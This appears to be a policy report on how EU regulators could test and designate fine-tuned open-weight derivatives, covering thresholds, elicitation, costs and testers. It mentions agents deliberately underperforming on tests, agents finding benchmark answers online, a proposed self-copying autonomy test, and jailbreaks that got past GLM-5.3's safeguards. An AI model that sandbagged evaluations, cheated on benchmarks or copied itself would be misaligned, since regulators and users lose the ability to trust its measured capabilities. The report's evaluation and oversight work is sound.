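Suppose a base model gets 60% of four-option questions right and its fine-tuned version gets 70%. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 42% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 4% of the time, so they would agree on 46% of questions. If they actually agree on 73%, κ is (0.73 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, which carries more information than its final answer.

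The two measures can disagree. A model might answer many questions differently while getting the same share right, which changes κ but not the profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They accept that a profile is unsuitable for catching a model that has improved at only a few tasks, which is the case that matters most here.

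Comparing answers could be more sensitive to a narrow change if regulators chose questions about AI research. But this measure was built for multiple-choice tests, and an agent that spends a day improving a training program doesn't choose from a list of options. Nobody had tried the proposed version for open-ended answers when the study appeared.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out scaffolds, better prompts and repeated attempts because none of these changes the model's weights. Training a model to use tools does count, because it changes the weights. The comparison would therefore include the start-up's reinforcement learning, but not the terminal and browser it later connected.

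This is a sensible way to decide whether someone has made a new model, but the Commission would still need scaffolds to judge what the model can do. Both questions would be easier to answer if testers ran the original and modified models in the same good scaffold. Any difference in scores would then come from the weights, and testers would still see skills that appear only when the model has tools.

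Measuring behaviour takes work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider substitutes that are easier to measure, such as the computation or data used in the modification. The Commission's one-third test is one such substitute. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to test how well each substitute predicts changes in behaviour, separately for each common fine-tuning method. Some of these methods update only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

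They also knew of no way to predict, before release, how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. This weakens the Commission's case for leaving responsibility for smaller modifications with the original developer, which assumes that the developer can foresee their effects.

### A separate line for autonomy or AI research

A regulator could keep the general score and add separate tests for particular dangers. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), Vanschoren, who also worked on the first study, recommends using both to decide which models pose systemic risk. He points out that a model can be well behind the leaders in general ability and still be dangerous in one area.

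To limit costs, Vanschoren would give the most demanding safety tests only to models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The second condition could catch a model specialized in AI research that falls below the threshold, provided regulators treat AI research as a high-risk field. His list of four main risks, taken from the EU's draft Code of Practice, includes loss of control but does not mention AI research by name. He also warns that safety tests are less mature than capability tests and often contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

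For dangerous autonomy, the line could be success at a specific task instead of an average score. Testers might ask an agent to rent a simulated server, copy its weights there and start a working copy of itself, and the rule might cover any model that succeeds in at least five of ten attempts. Testing the whole sequence matters because an average of the scores for each step would greatly overstate the agent's ability to copy itself. If the sequence has five steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time, it will complete all five only about 33% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

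The time horizon is harder to use as a fixed line. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so legal limits of 8 and 40 hours would both have fallen inside it. Setting the line at a reference model's horizon on the same tasks would remove some of that uncertainty.

If regulators decided that a particular model was autonomous enough to be dangerous, they could keep it as the reference for years, even as better models appeared. That would give supporters of designation the absolute standard they want, although the EU would probably have to amend the Act to allow it. An open-weight model would be the safest choice because its developer could not withdraw it.

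Reference models do not remove the need for good scaffolds. Hobbhahn and colleagues ask only for a simple scaffold with a few tools, because they want to compare models, not find each one's best performance. But which model scores higher can depend on the scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first scaffold and 9.5 points above it in the evolved one. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the reference model, the scaffold alone would have decided whether the law covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

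The danger of AI research comes from how much the research speeds up, rather than from a single act such as a model copying itself to a server. One leading developer has tried to set a threshold based on that speedup.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

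This threshold applies to a company's rate of progress, not to a model's test score. Test scores had become less useful to Anthropic by then. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated. Kinniment and colleagues also say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. With a threshold at two, whether Anthropic had crossed it depended on the difference between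 "about two" and "less than two".

METR then made its own assessment inside Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, like the JRC method, combines many benchmarks into one number.

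| METR's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would then not apply, but a rule that required a doubling "plausibly" due to AI might. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the policy and METR's findings.

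METR also reviewed the August report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy included the words "or expect", Anthropic could say this without first determining whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

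A law could use the same approach to require precautions before a dangerous model exists. The EU already does something similar by requiring developers to notify the Commission in advance about large training runs, but that rule relies on planned compute, which a developer can calculate. An expected rate of research progress is a judgement, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had expected more than it admitted.

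Outside reviewers need a lot of access to check such a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator could review secret evidence too, but it would have to justify its decision to the company and perhaps to a court. Access can also change a reviewer's view. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence missing from Anthropic's original report.

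Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but if the threshold were a legal line, someone other than the company would need to approve the change.

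Anthropic's threshold would not work for the start-up's agent, because a young firm has no long record of research progress to compare with its current pace. Regulators could instead run an experiment in which some research teams use the agent and others don't. If teams without it took ten days to solve a set of problems and teams with it took five, the agent would have doubled the speed of the teams that used it.

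That would still be far from doubling the overall rate of AI progress, which Cotra estimates would require researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure. Cotra puts the speed-up now needed at about tenfold, because good ideas get harder to find, and says that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. A regulator who applied the factor of two in Anthropic's policy to an experiment on individual teams would therefore set a much lower line than Anthropic did.

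## What it takes to find out what a modified model can do

Wherever regulators set the line, a faulty test can put a model on the wrong side of it. This happened in the JRC study's own data. DeepSeek made two models from the same base model: DeepSeek-V3, a general chatbot, and DeepSeek-R1, which had extra reinforcement learning so that it would reason at length before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran both on their four benchmarks:

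| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 49.9% |
| GPQA-diamond | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| MATH level 5 | 66.2% | 26.5% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| Overall score | 1.83 | −2.66 |
| Position against GPT-4o's score of 0.99 | Above | Far below |

R1 did badly because it kept running out of tokens before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 84% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA-diamond, well ahead of V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew their R1 result was wrong and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. But a regulator who applied the method mechanically would have covered V3 and dismissed R1 at the first step because of R1's low MMLU-Pro score.

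The EU's compute threshold would not have covered R1 either. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission could still have designated R1 for its impact, for example if enough businesses in the EU used it. But designating it for its capabilities would have required a sound test, and the token limit made this test unsound.

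### Why a low score proves less than a high one

An agent's success on a task shows that it can do the task, as long as testers rule out cheating and memorized answers. Failure is weaker evidence, because the agent might have succeeded with different tools or instructions or a larger token budget. Poor elicitation therefore tends to produce *false negatives*, which are low scores for models that have the skill.

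Small token budgets often make a model look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried larger budgets on its cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. If the legal threshold were eight hours, the token limit alone would decide whether the law applied. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

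AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the long tasks that matter most for dangerous autonomy, but barely affects short ones.

Larger inference budgets also raise scores outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Agents could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit more than one answer. Scores rose substantially in advanced mathematics and work in a terminal, but much less on medical questions. Newer models usually gained more, so a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. The cybersecurity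 agents had some help, because the software notified them when they had succeeded.

More computation doesn't always improve results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine agent benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort did not improve its accuracy.

Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A common practice is to report the score at which the curve levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this score is not well defined if the curve keeps rising. A regulator would then have to choose a maximum budget, perhaps based on what a determined user could afford.

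### Getting a fair result

METR (2024) has published guidelines for elicitation, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a similar checklist, which includes a baseline and a pilot study. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

Testers would first divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They can adjust the scaffold as much as they like on the development set, but they save the test set for the final score so that they don't tune the scaffold to the tasks that decide the case. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason before it acts, run commands, see the output and keep track of a long task.

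The scaffold should also suit the work. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. But testers probably don't need to try every commercial product. When METR (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, neither tool outperformed METR's default scaffolds. If the start-up has its own scaffold, testers should ask for it, since the start-up may have trained the model to use it.

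Testers also have to make sure they are running the right model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosting companies change a model's weights without notice, or offer versions with different levels of compression under one name. A small derivative may have no commercial host at all, so the regulator would have to rent chips to run it.

The next job is to read the failed attempts. METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

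| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses to try | Fix the problem and repeat the task, even on the test set |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the development set, then accept the failures that remain |
| Trade-off | The model makes a poor choice of tool, and correcting it here would hurt it on other tasks | Fix it case by case, or look for a general solution on the development set |

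DeepSeek-R1's failures were spurious because METR treats an incorrect token limit as a fault in the testing software. METR also lets testers count a spurious failure as a success without repeating the task. A regulator should not do this, because the company could fairly object that its model never finished the task.

On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, but evaluators can't tell which without reading the logs. Reading the logs also exposes undeserved successes, including eight cases in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online.

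Under METR's guidelines, testers can move on to the test set once they have fixed every spurious failure they found and dealt with at least the five most important causes of the other failures. They should still look out for odd results. An agent may have a faulty set-up if it does badly on easy tasks, or if its scores on the same task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten over six attempts. R1's 7.1% on GPQA-diamond should have stood out, because guessing among the four options would give about 25%. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model in the JRC data, probably had a similar problem, since it scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%.

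Sometimes testers should fine-tune the model as well. METR (2024) measured the effect by running successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. The raw model succeeded 5% of the time, and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Fine-tuning is therefore most worthwhile when a modifier has released a model with little training in following instructions. Testers could expect a smaller gain from fine-tuning the start-up's agent, which has already had such training.

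The last step is to repeat the test enough times. Suppose the agent succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks and the legal threshold is 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 44%, so the true success rate could be on either side of the threshold. If the agent still averages 35% after four attempts at each task, and the attempts are independent, the interval narrows to between 30% and just under 40%. In an example protocol for testing autonomy, METR (2024) recommends repeating the tasks until the interval, corrected for repeated checks, lies below the threshold. Otherwise, testers should treat the model as above it.

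To counter deliberate underperformance, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a better result from a model, that result should prevail. This rule would also correct honest mistakes, but only if the regulator is good at eliciting the model's capabilities.

### A margin for later improvements

Even a well-run test becomes outdated as people find better ways to modify models. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have brought out hidden skills in models, sometimes long after release. METR's protocol therefore adjusts the measured score for future improvements before comparing it with the limit. If a model's weights are public, the adjustment has to allow for fine-tuning by other people.

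The GPT-4 experiment gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. METR's own efforts added eight percentage points to the score of a model that already had competent training. If the legal threshold were 40%, a margin of that size would make any score above 32% concerning. But the figure comes from models released in 2023, and METR expected substantial room for further gains.

Adding a reasonable margin to a test result can't make up for a badly run test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Adding eight percentage points to the first figure would give 13%, which is still far too low. Testers need to raise the token budget first and keep the margin for improvements they can't yet test.

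A margin is also easier to defend for some decisions than for others. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can act on a projected score, because publication can't be undone. If the Commission used a projected score to designate a model for its capabilities, the company could reply that nobody has ever got the model to perform that well. The Commission's designations would be easier to defend if it based them on measured scores and used the margin to decide which other models to test again in six months.

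### What the tests cost

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted benchmarks that most developers could afford. Their rule of thumb is that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run on a similar model and take a skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. If a benchmark exceeded either limit, the regulator would choose a smaller set of its questions. Six benchmarks at both limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days.

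Simple agent tests fit comfortably within those limits. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used their data to calculate what it costs to test one agent, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices for harder tests:

| Test | Computing cost for one agent |
|---|---|
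| Seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Typically about $800 for all seven |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 problems, one of the seven) | Typically $163, but up to $1,600 |
| RE-Bench (seven research problems) | $140 to $840 for chips alone |
| MLE-bench (75 machine-learning contests) | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench (reproducing 20 AI research papers) | About $9,500 |

These prices are for a single pass, and they vary with the model and scaffold. Even the "lite" version of MLE-bench that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend could exceed their ceiling. Its 22 contests would cost about $1,600 at the same rate.

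A single attempt at a long task can be surprisingly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at a cybersecurity task and less than $60 for the most expensive. The total grows because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

Staff time is often the larger expense. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, until they built shared software that cut the work to hours. A time-horizon evaluation at METR involves about 1,000 attempts at tasks. In theory they can all be run in a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need repair. Several people then review attempts that look like cheating. The evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks in total.

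Some tests also need people to do the tasks for comparison. RE-Bench drew on 71 attempts by human experts. If each took eight hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $57,000. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement to an already good solution in the NanoGPT Speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. A regulator would pay for these comparisons once per test, not once per model, and again whenever it replaced a test that had become too easy. If the legal threshold is a reference model's score, the regulator may not need human comparisons.

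Here is what it might cost to test one derivative at three levels of care, assuming that a day of skilled work costs $1,000 with overheads:

| | Rough screen | Careful test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | $800 for one pass through the seven benchmarks | $10,000 for 1,000 attempts at $10 | $60,000 for 1,000 attempts at $60 |
| AI-research tests | None | $2,500 for three passes through RE-Bench | $28,500 for the same, plus three passes through MLE-bench and one through PaperBench |
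| Fine-tuning by the testers | None | None | $10,000 |
| Staff | $3,000 for three days | $20,000 for two people for two weeks | $80,000 for four people for four weeks |
| Total | $3,800 | $32,500 | $178,500 |

The RE-Bench figures use the highest chip price and leave out the cost of running the model itself. The fine-tuning budget and staff numbers are guesses, although two weeks for the careful test matches METR's experience. The totals exclude the cost of writing new tasks and paying people to attempt them.

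The biggest uncertainty is how long the tasks are. AISI mentions an agent that used up to a billion tokens on a software project that would have taken an engineer weeks. At AISI's prices, one such attempt might cost between $200 and $1,200. Adding ten tasks of that length, with six attempts at each, would cost another $12,000 to $72,000.

METR's 2024 protocol allowed for much more, up to $2 million and a month of work per evaluation. It was meant for the largest developers, whose training runs cost far more than that. For derivatives, the modification can cost less than the test. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the training run that produced the software agent DeepSWE would cost about $23,000, less than the careful test. The start-up in the earlier example spent about $500,000 on fine-tuning, and a thorough test would cost more than a third of that.

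### When a rough test is enough

Supporters of designation can reply that a regulator doesn't need to test every model this carefully. It could use a cheap test to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and run the expensive test only on those. Vanschoren recommends this kind of arrangement for safety tests.

Ndzomga's results support the idea, at least for ranking agents. From eight agent benchmarks, he kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even for scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks. But predictions of an agent's full score became much less accurate when the scaffold was new.

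A rough test therefore works better for a threshold based on a reference model than for one based on a fixed score. Testers can run the derivative and the reference model on the same short set of tasks and compare the results. If the law covered any model that completed 40% of the full set, a short test could easily give the wrong answer. But the comparison is least reliable when the two models are close in ability, which is when a regulator would most want to get it right.

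A screen could also miss the advantage of the start-up's agent, which was trained on long tasks and may do better only with a large token budget. Ndzomga's method leaves out tasks that few earlier agents could solve, and these could include the ones that would reveal dangerous autonomy. A screen for modified models should therefore keep a few long, hard tasks and give the agent enough tokens to finish them. Ten tasks with three attempts each would cost about $300 at AISI's average price, or $1,800 at its highest.

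Above all, failing the screen shouldn't automatically clear a model. DeepSeek-R1 failed a rough test because of a simple mistake, and a more expensive second stage would not have corrected it. Testers could have caught it by counting unanswered questions or by noticing that R1 scored 26 points below V3 on MMLU-Pro. For any derivative, they can run the original model in the same set-up and investigate if the modified one does much worse than expected. This roughly doubles the screen's computing cost, from $800 to $1,600, but adds little staff time.

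The EU's procedure allows for both rough and careful tests. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to pursue an alert, which is barely enough time for METR's usual evaluation, so it would often have to rely on a rough result to open a case. Designation has no such deadline, so the Commission could wait for the careful test before imposing any duties.

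## Who would test the open-weight derivatives

A careful test of one modified model costs about $32,500, so the total cost depends on how many models need testing. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site grew in 2025 to more than 2 million public models and 13 million users, and that users increasingly upload fine-tuned models and other derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. Some trees contain many generations of derivatives, and some models have several parents because someone merged the parents' weights.

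The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Google's models had 82,506, and Meta's had about 58,000, calculated from the ratios in the report. In the first seven months of the year, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or about 70,000 a year.

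These counts are rough. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Hugging Face's ratios imply about 32,000 Llama repositories, far fewer than the 80,000 that Pistillo and Villalobos reported for 2024. The sources probably differ on what counts as a derivative, for example on whether to include compressed copies. Such copies are common. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed builds and builds ready for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives. A regulator that had tested the original model would have little reason to test these builds too.

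Almost all downloads go to a small share of models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That would be about 30,000 out of 2 million. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that, among the 3,000 most-downloaded models, the top 100 took 53.4% of downloads in a July snapshot. But downloads show how widely people use a model and are a poor guide to how capable it is. The most-downloaded model was a tiny one that converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare them, and no model released in 2026 was in the top 25.

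Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that the derivatives people use, counted as those with more than five downloads, are concentrated on base models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. A regulator could test those developers' main models thoroughly, but it would still need someone to examine the changes other people make to them afterwards.

### The possible testers

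| Tester | Access | Skill and money | Incentive to find danger | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Full, including any private scaffold | Often too little of either | Weak if a bad result brings new duties | None |
| Original developer | Any published derivative | Plenty at large firms | Mixed | Can enforce its licence |
| Hosting platform | Every file on its site, plus download data | Too little to test each model carefully | Weak unless the law makes it responsible | Can remove files and accounts |
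| Independent evaluators | Any published derivative | High skill, few people | Strong | None |
| US and UK government institutes | Any published derivative | High skill, public money | Strong | Cannot compel companies |
| EU AI Office | Any published derivative, and private models by legal request | Can hire outside experts | Strong | Can demand information and impose fines |

The modifier knows most about the modification and has the training data, the logs and any private scaffold. But a hobbyist can't pay for a careful test, and a company may prefer not to run one. A regulator could more realistically ask modifiers for a short declaration that names the base model, the kind of training and any test scores. The declaration would take minutes to write, and the regulator could use it to choose which models to test.

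Original developers have the skill to test derivatives, but there are too many for them to test. Even the $3,800 rough screen would cost Alibaba about $270 million a year if it screened every new Qwen derivative. A developer's tests of its own model may also leave out the results that a regulator most needs. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published scores for coding but none for cyberattacks or the strength of the model's safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

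A test of the base model can also go out of date quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the new model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai has far more money and expertise than most modifiers, but anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried the same thing.

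A host such as Hugging Face has the best overview of open-weight derivatives. It holds the files, tracks downloads and records the parent model that an uploader declares. It could require declarations, run an automatic test that takes little compute on uploads that look like agents, and pass suspicious cases to a regulator. But a host also has commercial reasons to keep uploading easy and would be an odd choice to decide alone which models are dangerous, so its data would be more useful than its judgement.

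Independent evaluators can download open weights without asking permission. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Rival developers can also test open-weight models. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Z.ai, the model's developer, had said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for safety evaluations and security work.

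Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is unsafe, but CAISI independently rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In all, at least four organisations tested the model's cyber abilities within about six weeks. Evaluators who choose what to test naturally pick the newest flagship, because its results matter to the most people. Somebody would have to pay them to test an agent with 40 downloads.

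### What government evaluations involve

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models: Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI did these five evaluations over about eleven months, while people upload five new Qwen derivatives in less than an hour.

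The GLM-5.2 assessment shows what this testing involves. CAISI dated its report 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, using three kinds of advanced Nvidia chip. They checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark results. A similar check would have exposed the faulty DeepSeek-R1 scores in the JRC study.

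They then ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, plus separate tests of the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking. The mathematics scores would have been 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI also had its own software test, which Z.ai could not have trained on. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's test the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

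Even this assessment would not settle whether to designate a model for dangerous autonomy or AI-research skill, because none of its benchmarks directly measured self-copying or AI research. CAISI also tested the model as Z.ai published it, with its built-in safeguards in place, and that version may behave quite differently from the one a criminal would use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that someone could strip the safeguards from the later GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars in computing.

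The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It gave the model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. It thought its set-up slightly underestimated the two open-weight models because AISI had made no special effort to improve their performance.

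AISI's prices for computation are encouraging, but staff time would keep a careful test expensive. A full run of the network attack, at up to 100 million tokens, cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs would cost $460 or about $12. The $32,500 careful test included $10,000 for 1,000 attempts at agent tasks. At 28 cents each, which was DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost for a task it could solve reliably, those attempts would cost $280, but the whole test would still cost nearly $23,000.

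Neither institute can force a company to cooperate. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. This matters less with open weights. CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before the developer was due to release the weights. The model scored 32% on a test of building working cyberattacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

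### What the AI Office can do

The EU AI Office is the only body on the list that can both test a model and impose duties on its provider. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, carry out evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

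Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the law, if documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate the systemic risks of models in the upper tier. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code. Neither ground applies to the start-up in the earlier example, which is not normally a provider and whose agent is not in the upper tier. The lack of a legal ground would matter only if the start-up kept its weights private.

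The AI Office's capacity is a bigger limit. When the Commission announced the office's structure in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff across all of the office's work, which includes supporting innovation and international cooperation. Current public figures for staff who test models are hard to find. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their upper-tier duties.

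The office has been preparing to rely on outside evaluators, at least for large models. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A regulator could use the same scores to choose contractors to test derivatives, but it would have to pay them itself, because a hobbyist has no budget for evaluators.

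A second plan, to embed outside evaluators in companies, would do nothing for derivatives, because an anonymous uploader has no office for evaluators to work in. Amodei has also proposed embedding evaluators, and the AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings. These are sensible questions for companies like OpenAI or Anthropic.

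### Screening 100,000 derivatives

Nobody can test every derivative, so a regulator would have to narrow the field using information it can collect cheaply. The example below shows how this might work with 100,000 derivatives. Its percentages are assumptions, because nobody has published reliable figures.

| Filter | Share that passes | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100,000 |
| Capable base model | 20% | 20,000 |
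| Fine-tuned for agent or research tasks | 5% | 1,000 |
| Wide use or striking published scores | 10% | 100 |

Multiplying by the costs of the three levels of testing gives:

| Models tested | Rough screen ($3,800) | Careful test ($32,500) | Thorough test ($178,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $380,000 | $3.25 million | $17.9 million |
| 1,000 | $3.8 million | $32.5 million | $178.5 million |
| 100,000 | $380 million | $3.25 billion | $17.9 billion |

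With all three filters, the work is manageable. A careful test takes about 20 working days of staff time, so 100 such tests would occupy nine people for a year. The same number of thorough tests would need about 36 people, a quarter of the staff the Commission planned for the entire AI Office. The regulator would also have to test new derivatives every year. If it filtered 70,000 Qwen derivatives a year and the same share passed, these alone would add 70 candidates annually, and careful tests of them would cost about $2.3 million.

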